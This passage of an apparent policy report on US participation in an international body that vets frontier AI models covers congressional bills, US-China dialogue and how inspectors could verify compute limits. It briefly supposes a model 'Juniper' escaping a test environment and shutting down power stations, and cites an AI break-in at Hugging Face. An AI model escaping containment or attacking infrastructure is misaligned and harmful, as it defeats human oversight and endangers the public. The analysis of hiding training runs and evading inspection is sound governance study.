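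In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls against it. He also welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Two governments can run a hotline without a new organisation, so it is a simpler way to get some of the benefits of membership.

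### What powers would the body have?

If the United States joined an international body that vets AI models, the body's supporters would soon disagree about what it could do. Suppose a model passes its tests for hacking and biological weapons but is extremely good at AI research. Its developer could use it to build a much more powerful successor within months.

Those who mainly want common tests would have the body report the result to its members. Foreign governments could prepare, and American officials would decide whether the company had to stop. Those who want binding limits would say that a warning is not enough. If Juniper crossed an agreed limit, the United States would have to make the company slow down, even if Congress and the president preferred to continue.

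They would also disagree about when the body should become involved. A testing body could begin when the company finished training Juniper. A body that enforced a speed limit would have to monitor the training and what the company did with the model afterwards. The company might use Juniper only to design its successor and never sell it, so a rule about releases would not cover the most important use.

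The hardest disagreement would be over whether the United States could veto the body's orders to American companies. Supporters of common tests could accept a veto, because the body would still produce useful information. For supporters of binding limits, a veto would defeat the purpose, because neither the United States nor China would have much reason to slow down if the other could excuse its own companies whenever a limit became inconvenient.

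The companies' positions overlap. Lehane wants compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, which goes beyond comparing test results, but he wants Congress to impose the mandatory rules. Amodei wants a speed limit, but he also wants national governments to control releases. In June he wrote that the release of a model that fails high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The ban that Scher and colleagues propose would go much further than either man's proposals.

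### Do the companies want rules that protect them?

Critics suspect that the companies want rules that protect their own position, a problem known as regulatory capture. The Associated Press interviewed several of these critics in September. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said that the leading companies were creating "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), Rolfes argues that these companies can keep smaller competitors from growing by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and chipmakers.

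Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, criticized talk of existential risk for drawing attention away from present dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people. Her criticism matters for how an international body chooses what to test. A body that followed the Paris declaration, which focuses on loss of control and misuse, might say little about how armies use AI.

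In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic was then preparing to go public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to her company's recent pause in training and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". OpenAI had also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, so a quick profit from investors is a less convincing explanation for its warnings.

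Lehane gives the fullest reply to the charge. He wants the requirements to apply only to the few well-resourced companies that develop the most capable systems, not to start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. He also argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading companies now largely write their own rules.

This is a good answer for small companies that intend to stay small, but it is less reassuring for a newcomer about to catch up with OpenAI. The newcomer would face the full cost of the reviews just as it became a serious competitor. In the Juniper example, three separate reviews cost $9 million and shared tests cut the total to $5 million, so the newcomer would gain more from common tests than OpenAI would. It would gain much less from a speed limit that stopped it from overtaking the companies that helped write the rule.

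## Where Congress stands

Members of Congress have repeatedly asked President Trump to lead international work on AI standards, but they did so in letters, which a president can ignore. Nearly all the bills they have drafted concern American companies and regulators. These bills could still affect an international body, because they would determine whether the United States has a regulator that can order tests of a frontier model and act on the results.

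Most of Congress's work on AI is domestic. Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Few have advanced far. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Annoyed by the delay, members of both parties appealed to House leaders to act immediately, led by Democrats Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Don Beyer of Virginia (Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). A plan to join an international body would compete with all these bills for time.

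### The September letters

Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, made the broadest request. Her letter urged the administration to "lead a coordinated international effort to establish a global framework" for AI development. House Democrats were still circulating it on 14 September, when *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026) described a copy, so at that stage it was evidence of what Ansari wanted but not of how many colleagues agreed with her. Eight days later, Trump told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which effectively refused her request, whether or not he had seen the letter.

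A "global framework" could be anything from a list of principles to an inspectorate. Ansari soon signed a more specific letter to the secretaries of state and the Treasury. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, all senior Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent it on 18 September with Ansari and 25 other Democrats. They wanted the administration to begin a sustained dialogue with China at talks the following week.

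House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists four aims for the United States and China: agreeing on shared safety standards and red lines, setting up a permanent channel for emergencies and reports of strange events, dealing with the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and helping their researchers talk to one another. The members argued that the two leading AI powers have "no reliable means to inform one another" of risks. Officials could set up an emergency channel without a new organisation, but red lines are harder because somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed one.

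On 23 September, seventeen senators, including Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further and asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi Jinping on how companies develop, test and use frontier models. They wanted the talks to cover the monitoring of models, human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Amodei asked the UN Security Council for something similar on the same day. An agreement with verification would go well beyond US membership of the Network.

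The next day Republicans joined in. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, urged Trump to lead international efforts to set clear standards for advanced AI. Its co-chairs, Democrat Tom Suozzi and Republican Brian Fitzpatrick, and its AI working group wanted closer coordination with China on testing and incident reporting. They also wanted clear consequences for cyberattacks that use AI against American infrastructure. Pairing cooperation with a threat probably makes the request easier for Republicans to support.

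The Call for Control proposes that many countries explore an institution together. The letters from the Foreign Affairs Democrats and the 17 senators instead call for the two main AI powers to reach an agreement first, and the senators expect the resulting guardrails to become a global standard. Two governments can negotiate faster than 26, but this approach gives countries such as Norway or Kenya no say in the rules.

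Few members of Congress have signed the letters. Twenty-nine House members signed the Foreign Affairs letter, including Eleanor Holmes Norton, a delegate who cannot vote on the final passage of bills. The 17 senators who signed are about a quarter of the 67 needed to approve a treaty when all senators are present. Many other members might support an agreement if a president negotiated one, but the letters do not show that they would.

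### Republicans on both sides

Fitzpatrick's signature is the clearest sign of Republican support for American leadership on international standards. Other Republicans see foreign policy on AI mainly as a contest. In June 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China Select Committee, sent the Commerce Department an "America First" framework for AI. He wanted to free American developers to build and to prevent China from taking over the global AI market. According to the committee's *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025), he worried about both China's models and the countries China might share them with.

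The Foreign Affairs Democrats have the same worry, since one of their four aims is to limit the spread of advanced AI to third parties. They would raise the issue with Beijing, while Moolenaar prefers to keep other countries on American technology. Two senior House Republicans have also urged Trump to support cheap American models because they think China's growing market share threatens American economic security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Cheap models and common tests are compatible, and buyers might trust an American model more if their own government could check the results. But members who mainly want American companies to sell more models have an obvious reason to fear anything that slows a model's release.

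Several Republicans support domestic testing of AI models. Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in the autumn of 2025. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), it would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing and risk assessment before deployment. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Hawley's support for domestic testing is weak evidence of how he would vote on an international body, because a senator can want the American government to test every frontier model and still object to a foreign official seeing the results.

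The AI Fraud Accountability Act, a bill sponsored by two Republicans, Representative Vern Buchanan and Senator Tim Sheehy, is a modest precedent for cooperation abroad. It would prohibit people from using AI to impersonate others for fraud (Steptoe, 2026). It also provides for cooperation with foreign law enforcement when someone abroad harms people in the United States. Congress could write a similar clause for AI incidents, which would give foreign officials a contact in Washington but no power over American companies.

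### Three bills to regulate frontier models

Three proposals for regulating frontier models were under consideration in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table also includes two other bills relevant to an international body.

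| Bill | Main sponsors | Stage | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat), who wrote the original with Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Original introduced in July 2026, revised since | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Introduced | Require approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft | Put government evaluators inside companies and limit how fast capabilities grow |
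| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Introduced in autumn 2025 | Require testing before deployment |
| Sanders's superintelligence bill | Bernie Sanders (independent) | Unveiled in September 2026 | Ban superintelligence permanently |

In June Obernolte and Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, the workforce, education, research and international cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to it. In July the two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is based on one part of the draft. The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced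 in House*. It apparently leaves out the draft's material on international cooperation, which members can still take up.

Trahan's revised version goes beyond audits by letting the government block a model. Hashim and colleagues still consider it the least prescriptive of the three. If Juniper failed its evaluation in May, the regulator could stop the June release. But without binding federal standards, Juniper's developer would know less in advance about what counts as failing.

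Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, so Juniper's developer would need approval before releasing it. Schiff and other senators had already told the administration in August that evaluating frontier models requires a law. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks for a framework that is "public, durable, and technically grounded", so that American companies and their customers know the rules. The senators also gave the administration 30 days to explain its policy on limiting access to models.

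That letter followed the June order that took two Anthropic models off the market. Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. This could be an improvement for allies, even though a licensing law sounds stricter than a voluntary framework. A British bank that lost access to a model under a published procedure would at least know why, and what would have to change to regain access.

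The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They might be studying Juniper well before it finished training in March, at a stage when it could escape from a test environment. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. The draft's most unusual provision would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed the draft in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, shortly before the next presidential election.

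If Trump or a later president agreed with China to slow the growth of AI capabilities under Amodei's "speed limit", the president would need legal authority to impose it on OpenAI and Anthropic. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert and former Walmart executive, told Newsweek that it is uncertain whether the government has any legal mechanism for an industry-wide slowdown. The SAFE AI Act would supply one. China would have good reason to ask about this early in any negotiation, because without such a mechanism American companies could ignore a promise their government made.

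### Could the new regulator work with foreign testers?

To be a useful partner to an international body, an American regulator would need to obtain test results, share them and rely on results from abroad. All three frontier bills would help it obtain results, because companies could no longer refuse evaluation as they can under voluntary agreements. A regulator with permanent legal duties would also be a steadier partner than CAISI.

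Sharing test results with other governments is harder, because federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets unless another law authorises them to. If the regulator found that Juniper could disable a common kind of industrial controller, it could probably send Britain a general warning, but it would need permission from the company or Congress to send the full test record, which might reveal how the model works.

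In 2012, Congress passed a law that allows the Food and Drug Administration to share some confidential information with foreign regulators that can protect it, and to rely on their inspections of drug factories. Similar clauses for AI would let the new regulator accept UK AISI's results on the tests that the two countries share. These clauses would be short and probably much easier to pass than a treaty.

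The three bills would suit different international bodies. The MONITOR Act regulator could apply common standards as conditions for a licence. The evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could check compliance with an agreement during training, perhaps with a foreign colleague watching. A FRONTIER Act regulator could exchange test results, but without binding federal safety standards it would add less to the Paris declaration, which depends on national standards.

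All three bills would let states pass stronger laws. California might therefore require a test that federal law did not, and a foreign government negotiating with the Commerce Department could not assume that the federal decision was final. The commentary in Fortune warned in August that a fight over whether to override state laws could derail everything else. Leaving those laws in place avoids one objection to the bills but probably loses them some supporters who want a single national rule.

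Without waiting for Congress, the administration's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. If the audits are good and the companies can share them, foreign governments could learn something about American models before any of the bills becomes law. But another administration could easily end the arrangement.

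### Banning superintelligence

Sanders wants to permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which goes much further than giving a regulator the power to block a model. He unveiled a bill to do this on 23 September, while Altman and Amodei were briefing the Security Council. The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, led by a Cabinet secretary, to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

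If an American ban worked at home but no other country adopted it, Chinese companies would eventually catch up with American developers, who are ahead, and could build the forbidden system first. Opponents of a pause often make this argument. Supporters can reply that slowing the leaders gives everyone more time, since other developers learn from American models, or they can seek an international agreement, as Scher and colleagues do in their treaty proposal. A permanent ban would need such an agreement, because slowing the leaders only delays other developers for some time.

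A Cabinet department for AI would be a strong American counterpart to an international body. Its secretary could negotiate with foreign ministers, while the present testing centre answers to the Commerce Department and, increasingly, the White House. But the department would take years to build. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security from 22 agencies in 2002 and was still arguing long afterwards about how they fitted together. An AI department would have far fewer federal experts to bring together.

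Support for a ban or a pause grew after the Democrats' election victory. One congresswoman called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has also called for a pause. Amodei said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, which he thinks unlikely, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). His condition would require an international agreement before a domestic pause, whereas Sanders would start with American law.

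### Who would handle what

No single committee could approve American participation in an international vetting body. The House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee would lead on any AI bill, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, so a bill to create a new regulator would go through them. The House Science Committee would also expect a role because it oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI.

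A treaty would go to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee before the full Senate voted. The House has no vote on treaties, but it has to pass any law or funding that a treaty requires. The Appropriations Committees in both chambers write the spending bills, and they fund the Commerce Department separately from the State Department, which pays most American dues to international organisations. Sending a few CAISI scientists to a joint testing exercise is a small item in the Commerce budget. Joining a body that charges its members would need money from a different bill, written by members who may have no interest in AI.

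The Armed Services and Intelligence Committees matter because the NSA runs the classified hacking benchmark. A new Commerce regulator could promise to share results with allies, but it would not control that benchmark's results. The Armed Services Committees also write the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes nearly every year and to which members attach many proposals that would struggle to pass on their own. The 2026 bill, which Congress passed in December 2025, included provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Those provisions concern the government's own AI, but the defence bill would be a good place for a short clause telling officials to seek mutual recognition of tests with close allies.

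Slotkin would address this scattered responsibility by creating a bipartisan joint committee on AI safety. Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946. That committee had nine members from each chamber and could send bills to the floor itself. From 1954, presidents also had to submit nuclear cooperation agreements with other countries to it, so the same members oversaw the domestic industry and the deals that shared its technology abroad. An AI committee with the same powers could consider a testing law and an agreement with Britain together. The greatest obstacle is probably that existing committee chairs would have to give up some of their authority.

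Zoë Baird, a former adviser to Biden's commerce secretary, proposes starting with a bipartisan commission of congressional leaders, former officials, company representatives and independent experts (*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, 2026). It would have six months to produce a first report and would consider what information the United States should share with allies, which global alliances are most urgent and how to reach agreements with China. Members of Congress who dislike the idea of an international body could support a commission without committing themselves to anything. If Congress created one in January 2027, it could report that July, in time to influence the later part of Britain's G20 presidency.

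### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control when the new Congress meets in January. The majority chooses committee chairs, decides which bills reach the floor and can call hearings. Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become chairs. Both signed letters asking for an agreement with China, and as chairs they would set their committees' agendas.

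Hearings are the easiest thing to change. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues had asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings where AI chief executives would answer questions under oath and independent experts would testify. From January, Democrats can schedule such hearings themselves. They could also call Kratsios to explain which forms of international cooperation the administration would accept.

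Passing a law is much harder. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts will expire if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats will need some Republican support. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A testing bill might still become law, since Trump has said he does not mind guardrails, but a bill ordering him to join a global body probably would not. Congress also has no practical way to make a president negotiate seriously.

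Democrats are also split between those who would compromise with Republicans and those who want sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). One leading House Democrat undercut the bipartisan draft from Obernolte and Trahan. A party panel was already preparing AI policies in case Democrats won the House. Ted Lieu of California, one of its members, later signed the Foreign Affairs letter on China, so the panel has at least one supporter of international talks.

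Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, are starting the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to organise members who want a compromise. Newsweek reports that it would be the first congressional caucus specifically about the safety and security risks of advanced AI, and that it would also aim to protect American competitiveness. Whitesides wants members of both parties to agree on guardrails against the most serious risks, rather than do nothing or ban AI. A caucus can gather votes for a bill, though it cannot approve one or call an official hearing.

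Its founders present it as a project for American law. Still, Beyer and Whitesides both signed the Foreign Affairs letter, and Beyer wrote the SAFE AI Act draft with Jacobs, who led that letter. The same few Democrats are working on both American testing and talks with China. Their Republican partners, Moran and Maloy, have so far joined only the work on American testing. Support from either of them for a clause on sharing tests with allies would be a better sign for American participation than another letter from Democrats.

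Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican from Kentucky, expects little from Congress. He argues that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and pay for politicians' campaigns. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote in reply to a post in which Amodei promised to campaign for strong guardrails. Money gives the companies influence, but OpenAI and Anthropic are themselves asking for international standards, so industry money could push Congress towards a weak international body as easily as away from one.

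### What voters want

Members of Congress who vote for a testing law risk little public opposition. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans think the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek. More than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Sanders says AI became a major campaign issue nationwide in the midterms.

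The question behind the 91% figure concerned guardrails that the United States would establish, so the figure doesn't show support for an international body. Someone could answer yes while agreeing with Trump that foreigners should have no part in them. Distrust of the companies is just as hard to interpret, because it might make voters want an independent inspector or might make them suspicious of an idea that Altman and Amodei support.

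People's answers to a question about an international body would depend heavily on the wording. Many would probably see no harm in other countries helping to test AI models for dangerous abilities, which the Network already does. A question about approval power, such as whether an international agency should be able to stop an American company from releasing a product, would probably get a very different answer. A fairer question about the agreement that the 17 senators want would be whether foreign inspectors should examine American models if American inspectors could examine Chinese ones.

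## Whether China would join and comply

For an exchange of inspectors to work, China would have to open its data centres and keep its promises even when inspectors were not present. Americans disagree more sharply about whether it would do so than about any other question concerning an international body. One claim is that a body without China would bind only the United States and its allies, and another is that nobody could trust a body that included China. Neither claim applies to every kind of body, although together they seem to rule out every possible membership.

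China's absence would put members at a disadvantage if the body restrained them, because a Chinese company could sell a rival model while Juniper waited for approval. It would matter little if members only compared test methods, since British and Japanese scientists can learn to measure hacking ability without China's participation. Distrust matters most when members rely on China's word or show it their secrets. A hotline requires less trust, because if China never sends a warning, the United States is no worse off than it would be without the hotline.

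People who say China cannot be trusted may mean that it would break its promises, that its inspectors would steal American secrets, or that its officials would push for bad standards. Better verification helps only with the first problem, and it could make theft easier because inspectors would see more.

### What China has said and signed

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a report from Oxford, notes that China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Since then they have backed UN resolutions on AI together and agreed to limit its use in the control of nuclear weapons. None of these commitments provided for inspections, so they show that China will sign statements about AI risk, but not that it will let outsiders verify its compliance.

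China's absence from the Call for Control is weak evidence that it is unwilling to join, since the United States, Britain and France had not signed by late September either. China says it accepts international oversight within the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly. It has less influence over an initiative that Finland and Norway started. But "oversight within the UN" could mean an annual report or a team of inspectors, and China has much less to lose from a report.

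China has also started its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, in Shanghai. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the organisation has launched and that some in Washington see it as an answer to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. Its launch does not make it a vetting body. If it mainly offers training and technology to developing countries, it will compete with American exports and will not test models. Even if the organisation acquired a good laboratory, Washington would be unlikely to send Juniper to Shanghai for testing.

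Xi Jinping called for coordination on AI safety in July and November, but neither set of remarks commits China to letting foreigners examine Chinese models. In July he devoted one of the four main parts of a speech in Shanghai to AI safety, and urged countries to establish laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. He also called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 19 November, when Trump was in Shenzhen for the APEC meeting, Xi told him that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

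The Chinese government would probably find it easier than the US government to impose tests at home. Since 2023 it has made companies register public chatbots and pass a security assessment, though the assessment largely covers political content. It could add tests for hacking or biological weapons without the congressional vote or developer lawsuits that could hold them up in the United States. But China's lack of independent courts and journalists would also make it harder for outsiders to learn that the government had quietly exempted a company.

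### The US-China AI dialogue

The United States and China held one official round of talks on AI under Biden, in May 2024, and no more for the next two years. Chinese experts wanted the talks to resume. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Trump and Xi agreed to hold an official dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

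The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at the time that the two countries would use their AI dialogue to set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models" (quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). China did not publish an agenda of its own, and Xiao complains that this left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

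The first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Being part of the trade talks meant the dialogue had a date and senior officials, but it also tied the dialogue to tariffs. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that unrelated disputes derailed some earlier efforts and that others turned into airings of grievances.

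Xi then came to Washington for a state visit. On 24 September Trump wrote that leaving AI as it was "is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi said the same day that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign that Xi was open to some boundaries. In China's account of the talks, Xi also proposed that the countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

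During the visit, the governments agreed to hold a regular AI Dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The channel is close to what the House Foreign Affairs Democrats had requested a week earlier. Both governments confirmed the channel, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

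On 11 November Bessent said that, on Trump's instructions, the United States had begun a new round of the dialogue. He wanted it to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings. The two governments were still building direct channels for warning each other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

Eight days later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence. Trump told NBC that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. After six months of diplomacy, the two countries had a forum and an unfinished warning channel, but had not defined the guardrails.

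The channel could still be valuable even if neither country trusts the other's promises about training. Suppose Juniper escaped from a test and began shutting down power stations in southern China. Chinese officials might have a few hours to decide whether the United States had attacked them. A prompt call from Washington, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, because much of the expertise is in companies and universities but only governments can manage a crisis.

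Each government has also given the other reasons for suspicion. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and Bessent floated sanctions during a debate about whether Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao advises both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a round of talks. AsiaOne's *China's Xi calls for free and open trade at APEC summit* (2026) reports that in November Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips shortly before Xi's opening speech at APEC.

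### What inspectors would have to check

The value of a promise to limit AI development depends on how well inspectors can check it. They would need to find the AI chips, detect large training runs on them and confirm which models were in use.

Finding the chips is the most familiar of these tasks. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a coalition that included the countries with those factories could count new chips as they left. Chips already in use are harder to find. To locate them, Scher and colleagues, who propose a treaty banning large training runs, would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, measurements of electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Each method would find some chips that the others missed, but even together they would work much better on big sites than on small ones.

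A secret training run at the limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, 10^24 operations, would be much easier to hide than one 100 times larger. They put the price of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so a cluster of 1,600 would cost about $50 million. Running at 40% of its top speed, the cluster would finish the 10^24 run in about 18 days. It would use perhaps two megawatts of electricity, which a large factory could easily hide. A run of 10^26 operations in the same time would take 160,000 chips, about $5 billion and some 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 160,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity companies would have a good chance of detecting that.

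Counting chips therefore works better for verifying limits near the present frontier than for verifying the much lower limit that Scher and colleagues prefer. Better algorithms make verification harder, because if developers can train a frontier model with a tenth of the compute, they can hide the training in a building a tenth of the size. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took only about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

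Once inspectors have found a data centre, they must work out what its chips are doing. Most agreements would allow companies to run existing models for customers, so inspectors must be able to distinguish this from training new ones. Belfield's coded challenges could show whether a chip was busy, but not what it was doing. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could tell training from ordinary use. Such devices still need development, so inspectors would at first need continuous physical access.

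Each country would also have to trust the other's devices. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of its chips, and American officials would be unlikely to accept a Chinese company's assurances about its own chips. The two countries might have to design a device together, publish the design and let each side take apart random samples.

Inspectors would also want to know that the model in use was the one that passed its tests. A company could give them a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. But the company could show inspectors one file and run another. To guard against this, inspectors could put a random sample of recorded questions to the approved model and compare its answers with the recorded ones. They would need a copy of the weights to do this, kept in a building that both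 governments trusted. The weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and Scher and colleagues concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

Current methods could probably give the United States and China good evidence about each other's largest known data centres if both admitted inspectors. They would give much weaker evidence about small hidden sites and about what companies do with models internally. An agreement that relied on the good evidence would be modest but might be worth having.

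### When cheating pays

Imperfect verification can still deter cheating. In a simple model, a state cheats if its gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by its loss when caught. Suppose a government would gain 10 units of value from secretly training a forbidden model and lose 40 if caught. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected loss is only 4, so the government cheats. At one in four, the expected loss equals the gain, so the chance of detection must be higher than that to deter it.

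| Situation | Gain from cheating | Loss when caught | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Faster race | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Weaker penalty | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Faster race and weaker penalty | 20 | 20 | 100%, which is impossible |
| A government that fears the forbidden model | 5 | 40 | 12.5% |

A country would gain more by cheating on an agreement in a faster race, because a few months' lead matters more when AI systems can help build their successors. The agreement would therefore be hardest to enforce when it mattered most, which is a reason to negotiate early, before either side believes that one secret training run could win the race.

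The United States partly controls the penalty China would face for cheating. It could cut China off from advanced chips, but it already restricts them, so it has less left to threaten to withhold. There are good reasons to keep the export controls, as Amodei wants, since having fewer chips also makes cheating harder. But Washington would then need another penalty, or would have to offer some chips as a reward for compliance. China would need a credible penalty too, because the United States could also cheat. It might threaten to restrict exports of rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

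The last row of the table shows how much compliance depends on what governments believe. If Xi thought that a forbidden model might escape Chinese control, he would value it less, and weaker inspections would be enough. Scientific exchanges could therefore support compliance by persuading both governments that the danger was real, even if the exchanges verified nothing.

The model assumes that a state caught cheating keeps its gain. If inspectors could shut the project down in time, the state would lose the 10 as well as the 40, and any chance of detection above one in five would be enough to deter it. The model also leaves out how long the project takes. If inspectors have a 5% chance of discovering a project each month, they have a 26% chance of catching one that takes six months and a 23% chance of catching one that takes five. That difference is enough to change whether cheating is worthwhile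 in the first row of the table.

It also assumes that a country will certainly be punished once inspectors find a violation. But other governments must first agree on what happened and be willing to punish a powerful country. If a loss of 40 has only a 50% chance of being imposed, it deters only as much as a certain loss of 20. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of a suspected site at short notice, but no member used that right in the treaty's first 25 years. If an AI agency had to refer violations to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, China and the United States could each veto its own punishment.

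False alarms could also end the agreement. A power surge at a legal data centre could look like secret training, and if the other country withdrew over it, both would lose the agreement's benefits though neither had cheated. In the model, each state is a single decision-maker, but a company might break the rules without its government's knowledge.

Americans have some reason to worry that China would join and then break the rules. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors, so Soviet leaders had little fear of detection. The episode is good evidence against relying on promises alone, but weaker evidence that inspections would fail.

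### Chinese models that anyone can run

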